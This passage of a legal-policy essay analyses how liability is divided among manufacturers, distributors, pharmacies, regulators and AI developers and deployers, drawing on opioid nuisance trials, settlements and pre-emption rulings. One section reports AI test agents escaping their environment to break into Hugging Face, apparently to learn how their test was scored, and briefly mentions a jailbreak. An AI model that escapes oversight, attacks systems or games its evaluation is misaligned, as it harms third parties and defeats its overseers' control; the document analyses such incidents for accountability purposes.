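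Polster then decided himself how much the chains owed. The counties' lawyers put the cost of dealing with the crisis at $3.3 billion, a request he called the "sun and the moon". The chains proposed little beyond drug disposal sites and a take-back programme, so he worked from the counties' plan. According to BenefitsPRO (2022), he removed programmes not directly tied to treating or preventing addiction, and relied on a defence expert to allow for other causes of the crisis. He then held the chains liable for one third of the recoverable cost, citing the roles of manufacturers and distributors.

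| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cost according to the counties' lawyers | $3.3 billion |
| Recoverable cost, as implied by the one-third share | About $1.95 billion |
| The pharmacies' third, payable over 15 years | $650.6 million |
| Lake County's part | $306.2 million |
| Trumbull County's part | $344.4 million |

An equal split among manufacturers, distributors and pharmacies would give each group one third. Had Polster counted doctors as a fourth group with an equal share, the chains would have owed about $490 million. An equal split does not measure fault, but it is a reasonable fallback when nobody has offered a better measure. The chains could have argued for a different plan, but Polster wrote that they did not even attempt to suggest "plausible lesser alternatives".

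He also made the three chains jointly and severally liable because their conduct was "both knowing and intentional". The Retail Litigation Center's *Trumbull County, OH v. Purdue Pharma L.P. et al* (2022), a brief for the retail industry, objected that courts should divide a harm when they have a reasonable basis, such as market share or volume. The trial evidence that Goettsche reports would have allowed two such divisions.

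| Chain | Doses dispensed | Payment if divided by doses | Red-flag prescriptions | Payment if divided by red flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walgreens | 52 million | $316 million | 175,609 | $322 million |
| CVS | 40 million | $243 million | 141,651 | $260 million |
| Walmart | 15 million | $91 million | 37,379 | $69 million |

The two methods give similar answers, which helps the retailers' argument. Walmart had about a tenth of the red flags but could have had to pay the full amount. Red flags are the better guide to fault, since a pharmacy does nothing wrong by filling a legitimate prescription, though Walmart's count covers one year less than the other retailers' counts.

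The counties lost on appeal. In 2002 the Ohio Supreme Court had let Cincinnati sue gun makers for public nuisance, and the state legislature responded by amending its product liability statute. The amended statute abolished judge-made product liability claims and stated that the term "also includes" nuisance claims over the sale or marketing of a product. The counties argued that this covered only claims for compensation, whereas they wanted money to reduce a continuing harm. In December 2024, Deters (2024) wrote for the Ohio Supreme Court's majority in *In re National Prescription Opiate Litigation* that "also" adds a separate category, so the statute bars these nuisance claims whatever remedy a county seeks. The following month the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit (2025) vacated the $650 million judgment and dissolved the order telling the chains to change their practices.

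The counties lost because Ohio had abolished the kind of claim they brought. Neither court held that the pharmacies had checked prescriptions properly. The ruling could also give AI plaintiffs conflicting interests. A person injured by a chatbot usually wants a court to call it a product, because that allows a defect claim, but an Ohio county suing the same company for public nuisance would do better if the chatbot were a service.

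### Why the last firm in the chain is easiest to sue

Five trials over opioids as a public nuisance show how much depended on which link the plaintiffs sued.

| Place | Firms on trial | Result at trial | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Johnson & Johnson, a manufacturer | Liable for $465 million (2019) | State Supreme Court reversed (2021) |
| California state court | Manufacturers | Not liable (2021) | Judge left room for a claim with better evidence |
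| West Virginia | AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, the three largest distributors | Not liable (2022) | Appeals court reversed (2025), and the trial judge ruled for the distributors again (2026) |
| San Francisco | Walgreens | Liable (2022) | Walgreens settled for $230 million (2023) |
| Lake and Trumbull, Ohio | CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | Liable for $650.6 million (2021–22) | Appeals court vacated the judgment (2025) |

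Goettsche concludes that pharmacies are the easiest firms to hold liable and manufacturers the hardest. Five trials are too few to prove a pattern, and a New York jury did find the manufacturer Teva liable. But the reasons apply beyond these trials. A manufacturer is several steps from the patient, and somebody else makes a decision at each step.

The Oklahoma Supreme Court did not rule on fault, because it limited public nuisance to the use of land or property and refused to extend it to the sale of a lawful product. In California, the manufacturers won because the plaintiffs' evidence was insufficient. The plaintiffs said that misleading marketing had increased prescriptions, and they could show a dramatic rise in the total. But state law protected medically appropriate prescriptions even if misleading marketing had led to them, so the plaintiffs had to show a rise in inappropriate ones.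 Their evidence did not separate the two, and the judge refused to assume that both had risen.

AI developers could use the same argument. A state that shows only that people ask a chatbot many more medical questions than before has not shown that the chatbot gives more bad advice. To show that, the state would need doctors to grade a sample of the answers.

In the longest-running case, the city of Huntington, West Virginia, and surrounding Cabell County sued the three distributors. After a trial without a jury, Judge David Faber ruled for the distributors in July 2022. He found that doctors acting in good faith had determined the volume of pills, and that the distributors had the monitoring systems the law required. He also ruled that overprescribing doctors, careless pharmacies and illegal use had broken the causal link between the distributors and the epidemic.

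A federal appeals court disagreed in October 2025, in an opinion by Keenan (2025), and sent the case back for Faber to reconsider whether the distributors should pay for treatment and prevention (Insurance Journal, 2025). The distributors then argued that the appeal had left his findings of fact untouched (Mealey's, *Parties Debate State Of Public Nuisance Opioid Case After Remand*, 2026). In November 2026 Faber ruled for them again, finding that the city and county had not proved that the distributors' pills created a public nuisance (Beck, *Cabell lawyers didn’t prove opioid flood was a ‘public nuisance,’ judge rules*, 2026).

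In 2022 Faber relied on a West Virginia rule that the legal cause of an injury is the last negligent act without which it would not have happened. Read literally, the rule makes the customer the legal cause in the pharmacy case, for ignoring the advice to ask a pharmacist. If a court decided that the customer had not been careless, the legal cause would be the chain, which removed the pharmacist's check. Either way the developer escapes liability, although it was the only firm that knew about the wrong dose. Courts in California and Ohio ask whether each party was a substantial factor, and under that test both firms and the customer count as causes.

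The West Virginia rule therefore rewards a firm for having careless customers, which is a poor incentive for a firm that chooses its customers. The argument for the rule is that a supplier cannot police every use of a lawful product. That is persuasive for a maker of kitchen knives, but less so for a firm that can see what its customers are ordering.

Walgreens did not have this defence in San Francisco. Its own warehouses supplied its own pharmacies, so no independent firm stood between the suspicious order and the patient. The judge found that between 2006 and 2020 its pharmacies filled an average of about 83,000 prescriptions a year without first resolving red flags. Walgreens pharmacists testified that they lacked the time, staff and training to investigate, so the company could not shift the blame to them.

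### What a settlement formula measures

Most of the opioid money has come from settlements. In 2021 the three distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed to settle the claims of states and local governments across the country. The Wisconsin Counties Association (2024) puts the totals at up to $21 billion from the distributors over 18 years and up to $5 billion from Johnson & Johnson over no more than nine years.

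The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio's *Order to Establish Qualified Settlement Fund* (2021) divides the distributors' part of the lawyers' fees into 38.1% for McKesson, 31.0% for AmerisourceBergen and 30.9% for Cardinal. The table applies the same percentages to the whole $21 billion.

| Firm | Payment | Share of the $26 billion |
|---|---|---|
| McKesson | $8.0 billion | 30.8% |
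| AmerisourceBergen | $6.5 billion | 25.0% |
| Cardinal Health | $6.5 billion | 25.0% |
| Johnson & Johnson | $5.0 billion | 19.2% |

The order describes the duties as "several and not joint", so each firm owes only its own part. Polster ordered the opposite for the pharmacies.

The percentages in the last column are shares of a settlement of allegations, so Johnson & Johnson's 19% is not a finding that it was 19% to blame. The percentages also depend partly on how one counts the payments. Johnson & Johnson pays within nine years and the distributors over 18, and money paid sooner is worth more. With equal yearly payments and a discount rate of 5%, Johnson & Johnson's share rises from 19% to about 22%. The firms split their contributions to lawyers' fees in almost exactly the same 21 to 5 ratio, with the distributors agreeing to pay $1,292,307,693 and Johnson & Johnson $307,692,308.

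The amount a firm will pay to settle its lawsuits depends on its chance of losing, the size of a possible award, its cash and how much its shareholders dislike uncertainty. Fault affects the chance of losing, but so do the state's nuisance law and the judge. The day after Faber first cleared the distributors in West Virginia, they settled with the rest of the state's cities and counties for $400 million. Cabell County and Huntington, two of the places the epidemic hit hardest, got none of the money because they had gone to trial. Douglas, of West Virginia Public Broadcasting, quotes Cabell County's lawyer, who called their exclusion an irony.

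The sums can also differ enormously for reasons unrelated to conduct. The three pharmacy chains calculated that an award on the Ohio scale for the whole country would reach $496 billion, according to WFMJ's *Pharmacies fight $650M opioid epidemic award to Trumbull, Lake Counties*, nearly 24 times what the three distributors agreed to pay. The chains had reason to make the Ohio award look absurd, but a gap that large would be hard to explain by a difference in guilt.

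A formula is more informative when firms with the same role divide a fixed total. McKesson, AmerisourceBergen and Cardinal did similar work under the same rules and faced the same plaintiffs, so their split is some evidence of how they saw their relative exposure. The split between distributors and a manufacturer is much weaker evidence. If AI companies reach a national settlement with the states, a later court should be equally careful about using its percentages.

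### What developers and deployers can know, test and change

Like an opioid manufacturer, an AI developer is far from the person who gets hurt. But if it runs the model on its own servers, it also resembles a distributor, because it can see the traffic from all its business customers.

| | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Can know | How the model fails in its own tests, and what goes wrong across many customers' products | Who uses the product, for what, and which mistakes would injure them |
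| Can test | The model on general questions, and each new version against the last | The finished product on the questions its own customers ask |
| Can change | Training, built-in safeguards, warnings to customers, who gets access | Instructions to the model, filters, human checks, whether to offer the product at all |
| Usually cannot | See whether a pharmacist reviews the answers | Retrain the model, or see test results that the developer keeps private |

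Suppose the pharmacy chain sells 2,000 medicines. Before launch, it could have asked the app five questions about each and had a pharmacist check the 10,000 answers. At two minutes per answer, the check would take about 330 hours, or two months of one person's time. That is not much work for a company that plans to give the public dosing advice. A chain that skipped the check would have a weak case for saying that the app's errors surprised it.

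The same test also shows why the developer keeps a large share of the blame. The chain's results hold only for the version it tested. If the developer updates the model a month later, the app may start getting doses wrong that it used to get right, and only the developer knows what changed. In the pharmacy case, the developer had also already found the error, so the chain would have spent 330 hours rediscovering what the developer could have told it in an email.

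The distributors' duty to notice suspicious orders suggests a similar duty for developers. A developer that sees one customer's app send thousands of questions about doses could ask who reviews the answers, and cut off access if nobody does. Users would lose some privacy, because the developer would have to examine their questions. Developers can't monitor models that people download and run themselves, so they have to check those models more thoroughly before release.

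### Contracts that push liability downstream

Firms in a supply chain usually agree in advance who will pay if something goes wrong. Under its standard terms, a developer often supplies the model "as is", with no promise that it suits the customer's purpose. The terms cap what the developer owes, for example at the fees the customer paid over the past year. They may also require the customer to indemnify the developer, which means reimbursing it if somebody harmed by the customer's product sues.

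In the pharmacy case, suppose a court orders the developer to pay $400,000 for its 40% of the fault and the chain to pay $350,000 for its 35%. If the chain has agreed to indemnify the developer in full, it must reimburse the developer's $400,000, bringing its own total to $750,000. The developer ends up paying nothing, although the court found it more at fault than the chain.

A cap shifts loss the other way, from the developer to the chain. Suppose the customer collects the whole $750,000 from the chain, and the chain seeks the developer's $400,000 share. If the terms cap the developer's liability at last year's fees of $50,000, the chain cannot recover the other $350,000.

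These clauses bind only the firms that signed them, so a customer who never agreed to the developer's terms can still sue it. If the chain goes bankrupt and can't honor its indemnity, the developer has to pay its own bill. Courts in many states also refuse to enforce a cap that protects a firm from its own deliberate or grossly negligent conduct, which might include a developer burying a known error in an annex.

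There are good reasons for contracts to put some of the cost on deployers. A developer cannot predict every use of a general-purpose model, and a business that picks an unusual and dangerous use should pay for the harm. Large deployers can bargain over the terms and might accept more risk for a lower price, but a small firm normally has to accept the standard terms or go without. When a contract puts the cost on a deployer that knows less about the model and is less able to fix it, the developer has less reason to do so.

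A judge or regulator dividing fault should therefore ignore the indemnity at first and look at what each firm knew and did. The contract terms that matter to fault are those that assign work, such as testing doses and reporting errors. A pharmacy chain that promised to keep a pharmacist's check and then removed it has a harder time blaming the model.

### Who answers for what the software did

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, concerned a deployer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, set out on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel.

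Air Canada refused the refund. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

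The sum is tiny and the decision does not bind other courts, but the tribunal did reject a deployer's weakest excuse, which is to blame the software. It did not settle how to divide the loss between the airline and whoever supplied the technology, because no supplier was a party to the case. This is convenient for the customer, who can claim from the company he dealt with. That company can then pursue its supplier if their contract allows it.

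*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a victim can sue the supplier instead of the deployer. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. Workday answered that its customers control the hiring process and make the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed. She reasoned that discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and that a software company may become one when an employer gives it the traditional job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over nationwide.

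These rulings give courts a sensible way to distinguish suppliers, though they did not decide whether the software discriminates. A firm whose software recommends which applicants to reject has arguably taken over some of the employer's work, whereas a firm that sells a spreadsheet the employer uses to sort applicants has not. The pharmacy case is harder to decide under this test because the developer supplied a general model, and the chain put it to work answering questions a pharmacist used to answer.

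Google's AI summaries, on which a Munich court ruled in June 2026, leave less room for this kind of dispute. Google develops the model and runs the search page where the summaries appear, so it has no supplier or business customer to blame. It can still blame a reader for not checking the websites that a summary draws on. It can also blame the websites themselves, unless the summary contains something that appears on none of them.

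### Silence after AI incidents

Few of these disputes reach a court, so it matters whether companies answer for a harm without being taken to court. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harms and near misses involving AI. Both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5% of them, and in almost 45% of all incidents they were the same organisation.

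The database's editors had tagged 163 reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses. A response was supposed to be an official public acknowledgement by a developer or deployer, but only five of the reports met that definition. Many of the others recorded what victims, parents or legislators had done. Some quoted a company blaming another party in the supply chain. The publisher of *Sports Illustrated*, accused of running articles by invented AI authors, said that a third party had licensed the articles to it and assured it that humans wrote them. When a hospital tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors than advertised, its developer said that customers could adjust the tool to suit their practice.

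Richards and colleagues found no response from the large technology companies in the group of incidents where another business had deployed their language models. When these companies ran their own chatbots, they sometimes responded, as Microsoft did after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages in 2016. Richards and colleagues suggest that letting third parties deploy the models may have reduced the pressure on the companies that built them.

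The numbers behind this finding are small. The database depends on what English-language news outlets cover and what volunteers submit, and a company may have compensated a victim privately without anyone reporting it. The finding is a reason to suspect that an intermediate deployer shields the developer, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Microsoft's treatment of different victims is consistent with this suspicion. It opened an inquiry within a month when an organisation was the victim, but responded to Tay's harm to ordinary users with a blog post.

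### An attack with no deployer and no user

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance.

The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous, in an environment the agents could escape. It says the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had got out. It describes similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times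 during testing.

"California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards" (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports that OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". According to the state, the company also says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later.

No business had deployed these agents in a product, and no customer had misused them. The number of agents does not create a problem of many hands, because one company ran them all. In "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...", published in August 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, estimated that about 700 agents joined the attack and that their main motive seemed to be to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI could argue that nobody would have predicted this particular behaviour. But on Thompson's standard it needed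 only to foresee that agents with hacking skills and few safeguards might attack something, and the state says the company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Not knowing about the escape is also a poor excuse, because OpenAI was responsible for monitoring the agents.

The courts that ruled against the counties in Ohio and the state in Oklahoma objected to nuisance claims over the sale of a product. The nuisance claim here avoids that objection because OpenAI had not sold the experimental models to anybody. California law is also more favorable to nuisance claims. In the San Francisco case, the judge held that a nuisance need not involve land, and that Walgreens could be liable for helping to create one even if it could not end the opioid crisis by itself.

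Other parts of the San Francisco ruling will be harder for the state to use. The city had to prove that Walgreens knew its unreasonable conduct was substantially interfering with a right common to the public. OpenAI can reply that it did not know about the attack while it was happening, and that the break-in at Hugging Face is a private wrong for which that company can sue. The state partly answers this by listing other attacks. The San Francisco judge could also point to federal drug rules that Walgreens had broken for nearly fifteen years, whereas much of California's case is that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. A company's policy lacks the force of a statute, though breaking it can help show that the company knew what care required.

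OpenAI may also argue that it has already fixed the problem. In October 2026, in "How we detect frontier model misalignment", it said that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. The Ohio pharmacies similarly argued that they had stopped the conduct in question. Polster rejected that argument because the nuisance included people's addiction as well as the careless dispensing, and thousands were still addicted. California will have to identify something comparable that continues after the testing practices change, or persuade the court that they have not changed enough.

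## Counting the regulator's failures

When a government sues over a harm to the public, the company can argue that preventing it was the government's job. New York State and two Long Island counties, Nassau and Suffolk, faced that argument when they took a group of drug companies to trial over opioids in 2021. By the end, only Teva, an Israeli company best known for generic drugs, had not settled. The jury accepted that Teva and other manufacturers had suppressed evidence of how addictive the painkillers were and advertised them deceptively, according to D'Iorio's *Ending a landmark case, a Suffolk County jury found a drugmaker liable*.

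On 30 December the jury found Teva liable for a public nuisance. It assigned 90% of the blame to Teva and its distribution company, Anda, and 10% to New York State, according to Verus' *NY Jury Finds Teva Contributed to Opioid Crisis* (2022). Edwards (2022) reports that the jury assigned none to the two counties.

Teva settled in November 2022, before any judge decided how the state's 10% share of the blame would affect what it could recover. If the clean-up had cost $1 billion and the judge had treated the state like a careless accident victim, the state would have recovered $900 million. The judge could instead have ruled that a state seeking money to repair public health should not be treated that way. The New York Attorney General's *Attorney General James Secures $523 Million from Top Opioid Manufacturer Teva* (2022) divides the money into $210.5 million from Teva's national settlement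 and $313.3 million to end the New York case, payable over as long as 18 years.

A regulator's failure can affect a lawsuit in other ways. A court may assign the regulator a share of the fault that nobody pays for, the firm may look careful because it followed the regulator's rules, or the regulator's approval may block the suit altogether.

### A share that nobody pays

New York was in court because it chose to sue. A victim who tries to sue a regulator usually faces immunity, the rule that a government can be sued only where it has agreed to be. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims over officials' policy choices, even if those choices were bad.

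The Supreme Court applied this exclusion to a safety regulator in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). A fire in a lavatory waste bin had filled a Boeing 707 with smoke near Paris in 1973 and killed 123 people. The families and the airline argued that US officials had certified the aircraft even though the bin did not meet the fire rules. The Court held unanimously that the agency was free to spot-check manufacturers' work instead of inspecting everything, and that nobody could sue the government over the result.

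Four years later, in *Berkovitz v. United States*, the Court allowed a claim by the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine. The family alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without first receiving test data that the rules required. Officials may choose among policies, but they must obey a specific rule. Oddly, this means an agency with detailed duties runs a greater risk of having to pay damages than one with hardly any.

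Immunity means the regulator does not have to pay damages, but states differ on whether a jury may still assign it a percentage of the fault. Where a jury may do so and each defendant owes only its own share, the victim bears the regulator's share, which would be $150,000 in the pharmacy case. Defence lawyers therefore like to blame an "empty chair", someone who is not in court to answer. A judge who allows this should at least require the firm to prove the regulator's fault as carefully as the victim must prove the firm's.

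### Obeying the rules

Teva also attributed the surge in prescriptions to a change in medical standards that began in the 1990s, and said its sales complied with federal and state regulations (Carrier Management, 2021). The jury heard this and still put 90% of the responsibility on Teva and Anda.

Under the ordinary American rule, obeying regulations does not by itself protect a firm from liability. Regulators usually write minimum standards, and do so before anyone knows everything a product will do. The German judges in the RWE case took a similar view of state permits for power stations.

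Some states give compliance more weight. In Texas, if a product met a mandatory federal safety standard covering the risk that caused the injury, the court presumes the manufacturer is not liable. The victim can overcome this presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented information the government needed. Michigan went further in the 1990s and protected the makers of federally approved drugs almost completely, unless they had lied to the agency or bribed an official. Its legislature repealed that protection in 2023.

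The Texas rule's conditions are sensible even for a state that has no such presumption. A standard deserves weight if it addressed the danger that hurt the victim and the regulator had honest information when setting it. The exemption in the pharmacy case meets neither condition very well. An official who exempts an app from review has made no finding about its doses, so the pharmacy chain can show only that it broke no rule.

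### Approval that ends the lawsuit

Under pre-emption, a national law or approval bars state-law claims. Pre-emption is the most powerful of these defences, because the victim loses the claim without any court comparing the parties' faults.

In an early example, the Cipollone case, decided by the Supreme Court in 1992, cigarette makers used a federal law to defeat some of smokers' claims. The 1969 law set the warning on cigarette packs and barred states from imposing further health-based requirements on cigarette advertising. The Court held that smokers could not sue over the lack of stronger warnings in advertisements that ran after the law took effect. They could still sue over lies and over a conspiracy to hide the danger, because the duty not to deceive people isn't specific to smoking.

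*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) reached the opposite result. Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The Food and Drug Administration had approved a label that mentioned the danger but did not forbid the method. The Court let her keep her award because the manufacturer could have strengthened the warning without the agency's prior permission and Congress had not expressly barred such suits over prescription drugs.

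In June 2026, the Court decided a case in which the manufacturer did need permission. John Durnell had used Roundup, a weedkiller made by Monsanto, for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, the main ingredient, was unlikely to cause cancer, and had approved the label without a warning.

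In *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the award by seven votes to two. Federal pesticide law forbids states to impose labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Justice Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that a jury's finding that Monsanto should have warned of cancer is a state requirement. He considered the approved label a federal requirement, because a manufacturer that changes a safety warning without the agency's consent risks civil and criminal penalties. Since the two requirements differ, he concluded that the federal one overrides the state's.

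Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, answered that the real federal requirement is the continuing ban on misleading or inadequate labels, and that Missouri law imposes the same requirement. *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (Hjelmaas, 2026) explains that Jackson relied on a provision under which registering a pesticide is no defence to an offence under the statute. The majority read that provision as covering only the agency's own enforcement.

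| Case | Did the statute expressly bar added state requirements? | Could the firm strengthen the warning on its own? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipollone (1992) | Yes | Yes | Claims for more warnings in advertising barred, claims of deception allowed |
| Levine (2009) | No | Yes | Claim allowed |
| Durnell (2026) | Yes | No | Claim barred |

The majority had a good point that it is unfair to punish a company for using the label the government ordered it to use. But Thompson observed that officials who say they had no choice usually had other options, and so does a manufacturer, which can apply to change its label or stop selling the product. Durnell also worried that evidence of danger might emerge after an approval. The Court replied that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, that anyone can petition the agency, and that the agency has to review each registration every 15 years.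 These safeguards depend heavily on companies reporting evidence against their own products, and the tobacco companies' memos show that companies may conceal it instead.

Experts quoted by KCUR (2026) expected such a ruling to narrow Monsanto's liability in tens of thousands of cases. Hjelmaas adds that several federal laws on food and consumer products have almost identical clauses, so other industries will probably cite the ruling.

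In its ruling, the Court distinguished an earlier case about whether a pesticide worked, because the agency had approved the label without reviewing that question. An approval therefore protects a firm only on the matters the agency decided.

A climate change case tests whether companies can use pre-emption without any approval of their product. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 for local damage from global emissions. The companies argue that the Clean Air Act and the structure of the Constitution leave the subject to federal law, and the Trump administration supports them. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Grants Certiorari in Boulder Climate Case* (2026) notes that the EPA rescinded its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health in February 2026, a few months after the government had argued that the Clean Air Act displaces Boulder's claims. If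 both positions prevail, the EPA will not regulate these emissions and the states cannot make anyone pay for them.

The Supreme Court heard the case on 5 October with eight justices, since Samuel Alito took no part. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reports that several justices doubted the constitutional argument, while Kavanaugh spoke of a "wall of precedents" against state suits over interstate pollution. Boulder's lawyer said: "This case is not about emissions. It's about deception and about producers." Like the smokers' lawyers, he was trying to base the claim on conduct that federal regulation does not cover. Some justices also asked whether the case had come to them too early. A dismissal on that ground or a 4–4 tie would let Boulder continue its suit in Colorado's courts. The Court had not ruled by early December 2026, and more than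 two dozen similar suits could depend on the answer, according to Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*.

### Blaming a regulator that the firm misled

None of these rules determines whether a regulator deserves blame, but the moral case against a careless one is strong. A regulator can bind every firm at once, whereas a firm that adds an expensive safety check alone may lose customers to one that does not. A regulator can often demand information that victims never see. People also take less care with a product when they believe an official has checked it, so a careless approval can do more harm than no approval.

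In its defence, a regulator rarely starts the harm, and legislators decide how many inspectors it has. After an accident, the importance of the one neglected file looks obvious, but the official may have had a thousand others. Thompson's test is fair on these points because it measures officials against what they could have known and done with the powers and staff they had.

Blaming the regulator need not reduce the blame on the firm. If a guard falls asleep and a thief robs the bank, the guard deserves to lose the job, but the thief is no less guilty. Courts that divide blame by percentage obscure this because the shares must add up to 100%. The New York jury lowered Teva's percentage by assigning 10% to the state, but it doesn't follow that Teva behaved any better than it would have under a vigilant state.

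The firm deserves even more blame if it caused the regulator's mistake. Suppose the pharmacy chain won its exemption by promising that a pharmacist would check every answer, then removed the check. The official would have a reasonable excuse, so most of the 15% assumed for the regulator should move to the chain. But if the official knew the check was gone and left the exemption in place, the regulator should keep its 15% and the chain its 35%.

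The law can make such deception hard to prove. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that injured people cannot sue a company under state law for defrauding the Food and Drug Administration, because policing that fraud is the agency's job. Federal appeals courts have since disagreed about whether a jury may decide if a company lied to the agency when a state's compliance defence depends on the answer. A firm that misled a regulator may therefore be able to use the approval as a defence unless the regulator itself objects, which an embarrassed agency may prefer not to do.

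The Constitution protects a company's right to ask the government for weaker rules, so a court should not blame it for honest lobbying. But a company that argued for a weak rule should get little credit for obeying it. If the company knew of a danger that the rule did not cover, obeying the rule does not show that it took care. In its settlement with New York, Teva agreed to restrictions on its political lobbying, which a court probably could not have imposed.

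### Access to AI models in 2026

US law has no approval process for AI models like the one for pesticides, although several bills in Congress would create a regulator. Even so, the government has begun to influence which models reach the public.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Lawfare reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The order states that it does not create compulsory licensing. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have required licensing without a statute authorizing it.

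Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the department apparently acted because Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and that it used no formal testing process or agreed threshold. An essay in the Harvard Law Review describes the export rules as a strained fit for this purpose. Access returned on 1 July.

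OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI agreed to this under pressure and said such a process should not become the long-term default. In July, CNBC's sources said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

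The administration finished the voluntary framework in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had not published the text, and in early November officials were still refusing to release information about the framework. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders cannot tell which models it covers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reach much the same conclusion from different political directions.

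A company that has watched the government remove a rival's product will find it hard to refuse a voluntary request, so the government has power much like a licensing agency's. But an ordinary licence also comes with published criteria, a record of what the agency examined and a way to appeal, and a court needs all three to divide fault. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the system "almost vibes-based" and said the government had not hired the experts it needed.

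This makes the framework a poor basis for a pre-emption defence. In Durnell's case the Court relied on a statute that barred states from adding requirements, an agency decision on the very risk at issue, and a duty to use the approved label. The AI framework is voluntary and has no statutory basis, and the White House denies approving anything. A developer might still have a narrow defence where it had obeyed a direct order, for example if a customer sued because the government had cut off access.

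Compliance is a more promising argument for the developer, but a jury should credit it only for the dangers that officials examined. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the June order as aimed at cybersecurity risks. A model that passed a hacking test could still give the wrong dose of a medicine, just as the EPA's approval of a pesticide label was no evidence that the product worked. If the government keeps the tests secret, the developer may be unable to prove what its model passed.

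### Does testing make the state responsible?

Testing gives officials knowledge, and someone who knows of a danger and could act on it is easier to blame. Suppose a criminal uses a newly released model to break into a hospital's computers, and the government had been able to test that model beforehand. The state's share of the blame depends on what its officials did.

| What officials did | The state's blame | The developer's blame |
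|---|---|---|
| Ran a competent test and found no problem | Little or none | Depends on its own testing |
| Found that the safeguards failed, and raised no objection | Substantial | No smaller if it knew too |
| Relied on false results from the developer | Little, unless they ignored obvious signs | Greater |
| Declined access despite a specific warning | Some, because their ignorance was negligent | No smaller, since offering access is not a safety measure |
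| Had no access and no reason to ask for it | None | Depends on its own testing |

If regulators were blamed only for the second row, they would have a reason not to look. An agency could protect its reputation by testing nothing, much as a developer could protect itself by never asking how its customers use a model. Blaming regulators for the fourth row as well removes that advantage.

Officials could argue that they had no power to stop a release. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models makes this hard to believe, though doubts about whether that action was legal make the argument somewhat stronger. Even without that power, officials could have taken smaller steps, such as telling the developer about the flaw or warning hospitals.

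Whatever the moral position, the federal government would probably pay nothing in any of these cases. Deciding which models to test, and for which dangers, looks much like the spot-checking that the Court protected in the Varig case. A victim's best precedent is *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), in which a barge ran aground after the Coast Guard let a lighthouse go dark. The Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it did, it had to keep the light working. A hospital could argue that officials who chose to test a model had to do it competently. It could also cite the Berkovitz ruling if officials had skipped a step their own rules required, but it would need to see those rules.

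California's suit against OpenAI raises another difficulty because California did not run the federal framework. If OpenAI blamed federal officials, any percentage assigned to them would reduce California's recovery for another government's failure. By contrast, New York's 10% was assigned to the state that was seeking the money, so a deduction would at least have made sense. Blaming federal officials may also not fit the facts, because the attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing its own agents, and a right to see models before release does not by itself let officials supervise how a company uses them in its laboratory.

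## Testing the defence that the product is essential

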